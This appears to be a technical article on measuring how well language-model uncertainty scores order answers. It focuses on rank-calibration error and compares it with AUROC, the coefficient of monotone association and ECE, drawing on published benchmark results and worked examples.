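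Which method is better depends largely on whether the violations are real. Histogram binning treats the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 as real, while isotonic regression treats it as noise around a falling curve. On a standard classification dataset, Berta and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a binning method that could reorder scores. The binning method overfitted when it had too many bins, but isotonic regression did not. If each answer in the five-bin example is marked right or wrong and each bin has 100 answers, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06, so merging the bins is safer. With 1,000 answers in each bin, the standard error is about 0.02, and the developer has good reason to let the bins change order.

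## What rank-calibration found about existing uncertainty measures

Huang and colleagues used RCE to compare six measures: negative log-likelihood, semantic entropy, verbalized confidence and the three graph measures (Deg, EigV and Ecc). They tested the measures on Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-3.5-turbo. All three models are now old, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about the measures and RCE.

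The models worked on four datasets:

- TriviaQA, with 11,322 questions
- Natural Questions, with 3,600 questions that people had typed into Google
- SQuAD, with 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages, which the prompt included
- Meadow, with 1,000 abstracts of COVID-19 papers, for which GPT-3.5 alone had to write titles

The paper's tables give RCE for four correctness scores: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERT similarity. METEOR also accounts for word order, and BERT similarity compares vectors that represent the two texts' meanings. Each RCE is an average over 20 resamples.

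### Results by model and dataset

The table shows the RCE with ROUGE-L as the correctness score. The temperature was 0.6 for Llama-2-7b and 1 for the other two models. Only GPT-3.5 gave verbalized confidence.

| Target model | Dataset | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV | Ecc | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | TriviaQA | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.305 | – |
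| Llama-2-7b | Natural Questions | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.297 | – |
| Llama-2-7b | SQuAD | 0.187 | 0.332 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.359 | – |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.204 | – |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Natural Questions | 0.211 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.227 | – |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | SQuAD | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.179 | 0.137 | 0.304 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
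| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.487 |
| GPT-3.5 | SQuAD | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 | Meadow | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.278 | 0.289 |

No measure is best in every setting. The full results cover 60 combinations of model, dataset, correctness score and temperature. Likelihood had the lowest RCE in 37, and Deg or EigV had the lowest in the other 23. These combinations are not independent, since ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L give almost identical values.

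The best measure depends heavily on the model. Likelihood performed best in 22 of 24 combinations for GPT-3.5 but in none of 12 for the base Llama-2-7b. Liu and colleagues also found that this base model's token probabilities were a weak indicator of whether its trivia answers were right.

The best measure also depends on the dataset, even when the task looks the same. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both consist of short factual questions. For the chat model, likelihood had the lowest RCE on TriviaQA, at 0.022, but on Natural Questions its RCE was 0.211, more than six times that of EigV.

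Two of GPT-3.5's trivia answers show that likelihood can order answers better than semantic entropy. Asked what NASA announced it had detected on Mars, the model answered "Possible signs of life" instead of "flowing water". Asked which singer had a hit with "Feel Like Making Love", it correctly answered "Roberta Flack". Likelihood placed the wrong answer at the 93rd percentile of uncertainty and the right one at the 5th, while semantic entropy placed them at the 81st and 86th. Huang and colleagues picked these examples to make the point, so they don't show how often likelihood orders answers well.

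### Tied scores can raise the error

Verbalized confidence had a rank-calibration error of 0.487 on Natural Questions, higher than the average of about 0.35 for a random ordering of 20 bins. GPT-3.5 may have stated the same percentage for nearly every answer. An almost completely reversed ordering could also produce a value near 0.5, but that is less likely.

The binned formula handles ties badly. Suppose $k$ of the $B$ bins contain answers with exactly the same confidence, and everything else is in perfect order. Each tied bin counts all the other tied bins as at least as confident as itself, while chance differences in correctness spread the same bins over different ranks. The resulting error is

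$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2B(B-1)}.$$

If all 20 bins tie, the binned estimate of RCE is 0.5, whereas the exact RCE is 0. Neither number describes a constant score well, since such a score is useless for choosing between answers but doesn't put any of them in the wrong order.

Ties may also explain some of the graph measures' poor results with GPT-3.5. Deg, EigV and Ecc each give nearly the same value to every question whose sampled answers all agree. Many of the paper's example answers have exactly the same Deg percentile. Samples agree more often at lower temperatures, and at a temperature of 0.5 the three measures had almost the same RCE on TriviaQA, between 0.207 and 0.214. If 13 of the 20 bins tied, the formula would give an RCE of 0.205 even with no real mistakes in the ordering.

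### Does the choice of correctness score matter?

Huang and colleagues conclude that RCE is relatively stable across correctness scores. They cite likelihood's RCE for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, which they give as 0.065 with BERT similarity, 0.054 with METEOR, 0.037 with ROUGE-L and 0.039 with ROUGE-1. But their full results table lists those four values under SQuAD. The TriviaQA values are 0.039, 0.146, 0.038 and 0.039, so switching from ROUGE-L to METEOR nearly quadruples RCE.

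The change affects only some of the measures:

| Measure (GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA) | RCE with ROUGE-L | RCE with METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.209 |
| Deg | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| EigV | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Ecc | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.181 | 0.194 |

Semantic entropy drops from second best to worst, and likelihood drops from first to third. The paper's text also lists verbalized confidence as one of three measures that rank consistently well here, although its RCE is the highest of the six with every correctness score except METEOR, where it is second highest.

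METEOR's formula suggests a reason. It multiplies the score for matching words by

$$1-0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3,$$

where $m$ is the number of matched words and $c$ the number of unbroken runs they form. A perfect two-word answer such as "Roberta Flack" scores 0.94, but a perfect one-word answer such as "York" scores only 0.5. Since likelihood favors short answers, many of those it rates most certain may be correct single words that METEOR marks down. Semantic entropy also uses the probabilities of whole answers, while the graph measures compare meanings and depend much less on length.

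If this explanation is right, most of the increase comes from a quirk of METEOR, not from bad uncertainty estimates. The explanation is incomplete, though, because many Natural Questions answers are also short, yet likelihood's RCE there rises only from 0.034 to 0.046. Recomputing the RCE without the one-word answers would test the explanation.

Human grading would also help, but Huang and colleagues had no budget for it. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly names the football club Notts County, but the reference answer misspells it as "nots county", so only half of the reference's words match exactly.

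### Temperature and sample size

The paper also describes RCE as stable across temperatures, but this depends on the uncertainty measure. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA (with ROUGE-L), likelihood's RCE was 0.041, 0.038 and 0.034 at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Over the same range, Deg's RCE fell from 0.210 to 0.059 and semantic entropy's rose from 0.050 to 0.104. Likelihood had the lowest RCE at all three temperatures, but the second-lowest was semantic entropy's at 0.5 and Deg's at 1.5.

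RCE also depends on sample size. With a fifth of the TriviaQA answers, likelihood's RCE rose from 0.038 to 0.061 and semantic entropy's from 0.059 to 0.098, though the order of the six measures didn't change. Small bins are noisier, so comparing RCE between datasets is risky. Meadow has 50 answers in each bin, less than a tenth as many as TriviaQA, so some of the higher error on Meadow probably comes from its smaller size.

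### Critical difference diagrams

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the measures sometimes changes with the settings. To reach an overall verdict, they use *critical difference diagrams*, which Janez Demšar recommended in 2006 for comparing classifiers over many datasets. The procedure has four steps:

1. In each trial, rank the measures by RCE, with 1 for the lowest.
2. Average each measure's ranks over all the trials.
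3. Use the Friedman test to check whether the ranks differ by more than chance, and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to compare pairs of measures.
4. Place the measures along a line by average rank, and draw a thick bar between any that the tests can't separate.

For the Llama-2 chat model on TriviaQA, likelihood has an average rank of 1.04, so it came first in nearly every trial. A bar joins Deg and EigV because the tests found no significant difference between them.

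These tests assume the trials are independent, but many are resamples of the same answers. More resamples can make a tiny difference look significant without adding evidence about other questions. A diagram also hides the size of the differences, because a lead of 0.002 and a lead of 0.2 both count as one rank. Its results apply only to the trials it includes. On Natural Questions, likelihood ranked fourth of the five measures for the same chat model with every correctness score and at both temperatures.

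### Recalibrating semantic entropy

Histogram binning lowered the RCE of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy by 42% to 80% across 24 tests. With ROUGE-L, RCE fell from 0.100 to 0.037 on SQuAD, from 0.113 to 0.063 on Meadow and from 0.052 to 0.030 on Natural Questions. The true improvement may be larger, because smaller samples raise RCE. The values after recalibration come from the half of the data that Huang and colleagues kept for testing, while the values before it match those for the full datasets.

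Binning learns from marked answers, so the recalibrated score is a trained estimator with semantic entropy as its only input. On SQuAD it learned from about 5,285 marked answers, enough to train an estimator with many more inputs. Likelihood, which is not trained on marked answers, had an RCE of 0.037 on the same task.

Like other trained estimators, the recalibrated score may not work on new kinds of questions, because its bin averages come from one dataset. Huang and colleagues leave recalibration that generalizes across datasets to future work.

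*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that binned calibration consistently gave the lowest ECE but made confidence scores worse at ranking. Every answer in a bin gets the same score, which erases any correct ordering inside the bin. RCE barely reflects this loss because it compares only the averages of its own bins.

### Later uses of the metric

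Huang and colleagues presented rank-calibration in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference. Few later studies have measured RCE, and values for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Walz and colleagues recomputed RCE in 2025, but they used the original data and the same three models.

Surveys mention RCE more often than experiments use it. Abbasli and colleagues include it in their list of metrics, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a test for graded correctness scores. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) sets it aside because it has more to do with calibration, and compares methods by AUROC and AUARC instead. That reason is debatable, since RCE checks only the order of the scores, not their scale. Ou and colleagues compare methods using seven metrics, including AUROC, ECE and the Brier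 score, but not RCE.

The clearest application is in medicine, where a report on an X-ray can be partly right, so a graded score makes more sense than a cut-off. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* tested two models that write chest X-ray reports. For each image, the method samples ten more reports and uses GREEN, an automatic score based on matching findings and errors, to measure how much they disagree with the original. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of one model's reports raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%.

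For the RaDialog model, the method had an RCE of 0.015 with GREEN as the correctness score, while all three baselines had 0.045. This comparison favors the method because it also uses GREEN to estimate uncertainty. RadCliQ, a different clinical score, is a fairer test. With RadCliQ, the method had an RCE of 0.02, compared with 0.04 for word overlap between reports, 0.09 for predictive entropy and 0.145 for length-normalised predictive entropy.

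The lead was smaller for the second model, at 0.025 against 0.03 for word overlap, again with RadCliQ. With 20 bins, swapping two neighbouring bins changes the RCE by $2/(20\times19)$, or about 0.005, so a single swap could account for the whole difference.

A low overall RCE can also hide a failure on one kind of case. Across all of RaDialog's reports, the correlation between the method's uncertainty and the GREEN score was −0.53, so more uncertain reports tended to be worse. For patients with a collapsed lung, which was rare in the training data, the correlation was only −0.08.

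## How rank-calibration error compares with other measures of ordering

A rank-calibration error (RCE) of 0 means that more uncertain answers are worse on average, but it does not show how much worse. The table compares two uncertainty measures, with the answers for each sorted into five equal bins from least to most uncertain. The steep measure is the five-bin example used earlier.

| | Flat measure | Steep measure |
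|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers in each bin | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.75, 0.40, 0.20 |
| RCE | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.516 | 0.781 |
| Accuracy of the most certain fifth | 52% | 90% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 50% | 59% |

In the AUROC figures, a right and a wrong answer in the same bin count as half a correctly ordered pair. The flat measure has the better RCE, but keeping only the most certain fifth of the answers would raise accuracy by 2 percentage points with the flat measure and 31 with the steep one. RCE depends only on the order of the bins' averages, so a drop of 0.01 between neighbouring bins counts the same as a drop of 0.20.

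Other measures of ordering agree with AUROC here. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers a system keeps against the share it keeps. The excess is the area under this curve minus the area for an ideal ordering, which would reject every wrong answer before any right one. Averaged over the five possible numbers of bins to keep, the excess is 0.28 for the flat measure and 0.11 for the steep one, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for a random ordering.

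An RCE estimated from real answers does depend on steepness, but only because of sampling error. With 100 answers in each of the flat measure's bins, each bin's average has a standard error of 0.05, five times the true difference between neighbouring bins. The order of the bins would then be largely due to chance, and the estimated RCE would average about 0.33, compared with 0.40 for a completely random order of five bins. With a million answers per bin, it would be practically 0. A flat curve therefore raises the estimated RCE on a small dataset but not on a very large one, even though the measure is equally useless on both.

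### Useless scores and backward scores

Under the exact definition, a score that is the same for every answer has an RCE of 0, while a continuous score unrelated to correctness has an RCE of 1/2. A continuous score that ranks answers backwards also has an RCE of 1/2. If a share $F$ of answers is less uncertain than a given answer, then in a fully reversed ordering a share $1-F$ has higher expected correctness. These shares differ by $|1-2F|$, which averages 1/2 because $F$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. RCE therefore doesn't distinguish a reversed score from an unrelated one, although only the reversed score becomes a good one when its sign is changed.

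The binned estimate gives different values. Suppose the $B$ bins have a random order of correctness. The correctness rank of any bin is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to $B$, and the average distance between two such ranks is $(B^2-1)/(3B)$. Dividing by $B-1$, as the estimate does, gives

$$\frac{B+1}{3B},$$

or 0.35 with 20 bins. If the order is exactly reversed and $B$ is even, the estimate is $B/(2(B-1))$, or 0.53 with 20 bins.

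| Score | Exact RCE | Estimate with 20 bins | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Continuous and unrelated to correctness | 0.50 | about 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Continuous and fully reversed | 0.50 | 0.53 | below 0.5 |
| Continuous and rank-calibrated | 0 | near 0 with enough data | above 0.5 |

The first row matters for current models because their scores are often tied. Müller and colleagues found that models asked to state their confidence default to a few high values. Anyone reporting an RCE for such a score needs to explain how the calculation treats ties, since that choice alone can move the result from 0 to 0.5.

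### The shape of the ROC curve

For answers that are either right or wrong, AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, while RCE concerns the curve's shape.

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, exactly when the chance of the event never falls as the score rises. Here the event is a right answer and the score is confidence. The argument rests on the slope. Loosening the cut-off past answers of uncertainty $u$, a share $r(u)$ of which are right, moves the curve up by those right answers and across by the wrong ones. The slope there is

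$$\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{r(u)}{1-r(u)},$$

where $a$ is the target model's overall accuracy. The slope rises and falls with $r(u)$, so a falling expected-correctness curve gives a slope that keeps falling too.

The flat measure's curve has slopes of 1.08, 1.04, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.92, so it is concave but stays close to the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. The steep measure's curve has slopes of 6.25, 1.62, 2.08, 0.46 and 0.17. It rises far above the diagonal but is not concave, because its slope increases between the second and third bins.

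Where the ROC curve has a dent, choosing answers partly at random can work better than following the score. Accepting the first two bins admits 54.2% of the right answers and 19.5% of the wrong ones. Accepting the first bin and a random half of the next two admits 55.1% of the right answers and 18.3% of the wrong ones. Gneiting and Vogel quote medical researchers who call it "irrational" to use a score with a non-concave curve directly. Isotonic regression removes the dent by merging the second and third bins.

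A concave ROC curve is a slightly weaker condition than rank-calibration because the curve can have straight stretches, where expected correctness stays level. In the extreme case, the whole curve is the straight diagonal. A constant score and a continuous random score both have this ROC curve, but their exact RCEs are 0 and 1/2, respectively.

*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) argues that ROC curves should be concave, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that curves from real data rarely are. With a continuous score, almost every value belongs to a single answer, so the observed share of right answers at that value is 0 or 1. The raw curve can then be concave only if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Binning the scores loosens this requirement, and RCE measures how far the bins are from meeting it.

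### Averaging AUROC over every cut-off

RCE avoids the cut-off that AUROC needs when correctness scores are graded. Walz and colleagues also avoid it, by extending AUROC to graded scores.

Their simpler option is the concordance index, which comes from medical statistics. Draw two answers with different correctness scores. The index is the chance that the better answer has the lower uncertainty, with ties in uncertainty counting half:

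$$\text{C}=\Pr(U'<U''\mid A'>A'')+\tfrac12\Pr(U'=U''\mid A'>A'').$$

The *coefficient of monotone association* (CMA) uses the same pairs but gives each one a weight equal to the difference between the two answers' correctness ranks. Confusing an excellent answer with a terrible one therefore costs more than confusing two similar ones. If no two answers have the same correctness score, CMA is also a weighted average of AUROC over every possible cut-off:

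$$\text{CMA}=6\int_0^1\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\text{AUROC}_\alpha\,d\alpha,$$

where $\text{AUROC}_\alpha$ is the AUROC when the cut-off marks a share $\alpha$ of the answers wrong. The share of pairs that have one answer on each side of that cut-off is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and the factor of 6 makes the weights add up to 1. A cut-off that splits the answers in half counts nearly three times as much as one that marks only 10% of them wrong.

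In the earlier three-answer example, the cut-off decided which of two measures had the better AUROC. Both measures have the same CMA, 0.75, and the same concordance index, 2/3. Each puts one pair of neighbouring answers in the wrong order, so neither should score higher than the other.

CMA and the concordance index both equal AUROC when answers are simply right or wrong. Both are 1/2 for an uncertainty score unrelated to correctness, and both reach 1 only if better answers always have lower uncertainty. Squaring every correctness score can change RCE but changes neither of these statistics. Without ties, CMA is $(\rho+1)/2$, where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and the concordance index is $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation. Walz and colleagues slightly prefer CMA because it depends less on how finely the correctness score divides the answers.

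RCE is closer to these statistics than its definition suggests. If no bins tie, its binned estimate is a rescaled version of Spearman's footrule, which sums the absolute differences between two rankings. The main difference is that CMA ranks individual answers, while RCE ranks bin averages. Averaging hundreds of answers removes most of the scatter around the expected-correctness curve, and the amount of scatter distinguishes a weak relation from a strong one.

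### Where RCE and CMA disagree

Walz and colleagues calculated RCE, CMA and the concordance index on Huang and colleagues' data for 180 configurations, which combined three models, three question-answering datasets, five uncertainty measures and four correctness scores. They found that RCE was only loosely related to the other two statistics.

The table lists Huang and colleagues' RCE values alongside Walz and colleagues' CMA values for Llama-2-7b-chat at a temperature of 0.6, with ROUGE-L as the correctness score. Lower RCE and higher CMA are better.

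| Dataset | Statistic | Likelihood | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV | Ecc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | RCE | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| TriviaQA | CMA | 0.750 | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.721 |
| Natural Questions | RCE | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.198 |
| Natural Questions | CMA | 0.554 | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| SQuAD | RCE | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.239 |
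| SQuAD | CMA | 0.559 | 0.513 | 0.423 | 0.429 | 0.475 |

On TriviaQA, likelihood has the lowest RCE with all four correctness scores, but semantic entropy always has the highest CMA. The gap is widest with METEOR, where likelihood has an RCE of 0.034 and a CMA of 0.671, compared with 0.075 and 0.712 for semantic entropy. On SQuAD, likelihood is best by both statistics with all four scores, but in the other eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and correctness score for this model, the method with the best RCE is not the one with the best CMA.

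The table also includes a real example of the flat and steep measures. Likelihood on SQuAD has an RCE of 0.052, so average quality falls fairly steadily as uncertainty rises, but its CMA of 0.559 is not far above chance. Ecc on TriviaQA has a much worse RCE, 0.141, but a much better CMA, 0.721. A developer choosing which answers to withhold would get more help from Ecc on TriviaQA than from likelihood on SQuAD.

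Deg's RCE on SQuAD is 0.177, about half of what a random ordering would give, yet its CMA of 0.423 is worse than random. Averages and ranks can give opposite results when correctness is graded on a scale. Suppose 40% of a model's more certain answers score 1 and the rest score 0, while all of its less certain answers score 0.3. The more certain answers are better on average, 0.4 against 0.3. But if we draw one answer from each group, the more certain one scores higher only 40% of the time. In such a case, RCE is the better measure for a developer who wants the highest average quality, because it uses averages. The conflict disappears if answers are marked only right or wrong.

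Determining whether this explains the SQuAD results would require the individual scores. SQuAD is unusual in any case, because CMA was below 1/2 in 23 of its 60 configurations but above 1/2 in all 120 on the other two datasets. Walz and colleagues suggest that questions about a supplied passage make a model uncertain about exact wording as well as facts.

CMA also depends on the choice of correctness score. For the base Llama-2-7b on SQuAD, Deg has a CMA of 0.624 with BERT similarity and 0.453 with ROUGE-L, so the same measure looks helpful or harmful depending on how the evaluator grades answers. Walz and colleagues provide a significance test for the difference between two measures on the same answers, which RCE lacks. With thousands of answers, the test detects tiny differences. In one comparison, EigV's CMA of 0.686 was significantly higher than Deg's 0.684 at the 1% level, but that difference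 is too small to guide the choice between them.

### A perfect RCE from weak features

The steepness problem is worst for trained estimators. An estimator that perfectly minimises squared error outputs the true probability of a correct answer given its features, so it is calibrated and, by Huang and colleagues' theorem, also rank-calibrated.

An estimator can have an RCE of 0 even if its features barely predict correctness. Suppose its only input is whether the question contains a digit, half of the questions do, and the target model gets 51% of those right and 49% of the others. The ideal estimator outputs 0.51 or 0.49, which gives it an ECE and RCE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.51. An ideal estimator that reads hidden activations also has an ECE and RCE of 0, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones much better. RCE therefore can't show whether the activations were worth adding, but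 AUROC can, and so can squared error, which falls as the features become more informative.

RCE is more useful for finding faults in an imperfect estimator. An estimator that has overfitted, or that is used on a new kind of question, may not give its highest scores to the best answers. The indication diagram shows where this happens.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, similarly criticize calibration because a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. They also point out that a score calibrated on a whole benchmark can be badly calibrated on part of it. Their formal example uses the questions the model got wrong, which proves little, since any confidence above zero is too high for an answer already known to be wrong. The point is stronger for groups defined in advance, such as topics, and it also applies to RCE.

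Their main proposal is to test whether confidence scores obey the laws of probability. They compared three scores on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, each based on 16 sampled answers per question. A model's confidence scores for all the different answers to one question should add up to 1, but the stated percentages missed that total by 5.1 on average. Another test used questions that need two facts. Supplying the first fact should not lower the model's confidence, because only part of the original problem remains, but confidence measured by agreement among the samples fell on 31% of questions.

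Some of those drops must be due to chance, because a share based on 16 samples can have a standard error of 0.125, but Matta and colleagues describe many of the drops as substantial. The stated percentages broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, mainly because they were nearly always close to 100%. A score that often breaks the rule can evidently still be more useful than one that rarely does, since the agreement score was by far the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.825, against 0.559 for the stated percentages, where 0.5 is chance.

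*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, so it can't show whether answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The same objection applies to RCE. Like ECE, RCE can also be low when the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors in the marks

All of these statistics depend on marks that may be wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* works out what happens if a grader flips each right-or-wrong mark at random with probability $p$:

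$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}+p.$$

With 10% of the marks flipped, an AUROC of 0.85 falls to 0.78. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, and the methods stay in the same order. However, the formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Random grading errors lower the AUROC more when the target model is accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time, flipping 10% of the marks means that half the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the AUROC falls to about 0.67.

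Such errors don't change the exact RCE. Flipping each mark with probability $p$ changes a bin's accuracy from $r$ to $(1-2p)r+p$, which keeps the bins in the same order as long as $p$ is below 1/2. The steep measure's bins become 0.82, 0.66, 0.70, 0.42 and 0.26, and its RCE is still 0.10. But the curve is flatter, so an evaluator needs more answers to estimate the RCE.

Grading errors are more dangerous when they depend on the answer being graded. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* compared eight uncertainty methods under seven correctness scores, on four models and four datasets, and traced much of the disagreement among the results to answer length. Likelihood tends to rate longer answers as more uncertain, and the F1 version of ROUGE-L tends to score them lower. Because of this shared bias, likelihood appears to predict model errors that are actually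 grading errors. Using an answer's word or character count as the uncertainty measure performed competitively with real uncertainty methods under correctness scores based on shared wording or text similarity, but ranked last when language models graded the answers.

RCE does not protect against this grading bias, and a small example suggests that the bias can distort it more than AUROC. Suppose 60% of answers are correct at every level of a continuous uncertainty measure, so the measure is useless. The share of long answers is 0 in the most certain of five bins and rises to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in the others, and the grader marks every long answer wrong. The measured accuracies are then 0.60, 0.54, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.36. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.60, which an evaluator would still consider weak, while RCE drops to 0, which is a perfect score.

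Researchers can also make a method look better through their choice of grader, deliberately or not. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first with an average over several language-model judges and then with the correctness score that most favored the method. Perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44%, and answer length's rose from 31% to 56%.

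The paper recommends calculating AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate can reach 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halves it. RCE has a small advantage because it accepts graded scores and can use the judges' average mark directly. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, so people still need to check a sample.

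### Ordering within a long answer

A long answer can be partly right, so a score that orders whole answers well may fail to locate the mistakes inside them. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* tests this with SALT, a benchmark that generates six kinds of long-answer task, such as multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. Each task has exactly one correct answer, so a program can mark every line and every smaller piece, such as a matrix entry, without a judge.

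Across more than 50 models, AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for single pieces. For many models, the AUROC for pieces within the same answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. A developer could use the scores to choose which line to recheck, but often couldn't use them to choose which piece.

Part of this weakness may come from the scoring. SALT matches pieces by position, so if a model skips one DNA letter, most of the later ones can be marked wrong even if the model translated each correctly and its confidence in them was reasonable. The paper reports that more flexible matching changes the results on some tasks, but keeps strict matching as the more realistic test.

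The results also depend on whether the comparison pools pieces from different answers. Suppose a model gives every piece of an easy answer a confidence of 0.9 and every piece of an equally long hard answer 0.3, and these match the shares of pieces that are right. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, and the pooled RCE and ECE are 0. Within either answer, every piece has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't help anyone find an error. The within-answer AUROC is therefore the one that matters to someone trying to correct a long answer.

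The researchers compared models with and without training to reason, and with and without a prompt to think step by step. Reasoning improved precision, the share of generated pieces that were right, by 78% in relative terms and ECE by 61%, but it made the ordering worse, lowering AUROC by 23%. They attribute the better ECE to higher accuracy and found no significant additional effect from reasoning itself. AUROC may have fallen because reasoning removes the errors that were easiest to detect. A developer who judged by ECE alone would conclude that the reasoning models' confidence was more reliable.

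### Confidence over many steps

An agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by taking many actions in turn, can have a confidence score for each step and one for the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that good calibration on the steps doesn't guarantee good calibration on the task. Suppose an agent takes two steps, states 0.9 confidence for each, and gets each right 90% of the time. Both steps succeed 81% of the time if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. The step scores are equally well calibrated in all three cases. Over 50 steps the range is far wider, and Lin and colleagues found that step errors in real runs are linked.

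They therefore measure calibration at checkpoints during a run. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that uses only the current step number.

Pooling the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, an agent might report 0.7 confidence throughout, while 80% of the runs it scores early succeed but only 60% of those it scores late. With equal numbers of early and late scores, the pooled success rate is 70% and the ECE is 0, although the late scores are too high by 0.1. The same pooling would distort AUROC and RCE, because a score could do better on these measures merely by reflecting how long a run has lasted. Comparing runs at the same step avoids this.

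Even a perfect ordering of runs by their chance of success wouldn't be enough to decide when to interrupt one. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how much an intervention would change the outcome. If a run has a 20% chance of success and a restart would have the same chance, stopping it only wastes the work already done. A run with a 60% chance may be the better one to interrupt if a person could fix its problem in a minute.
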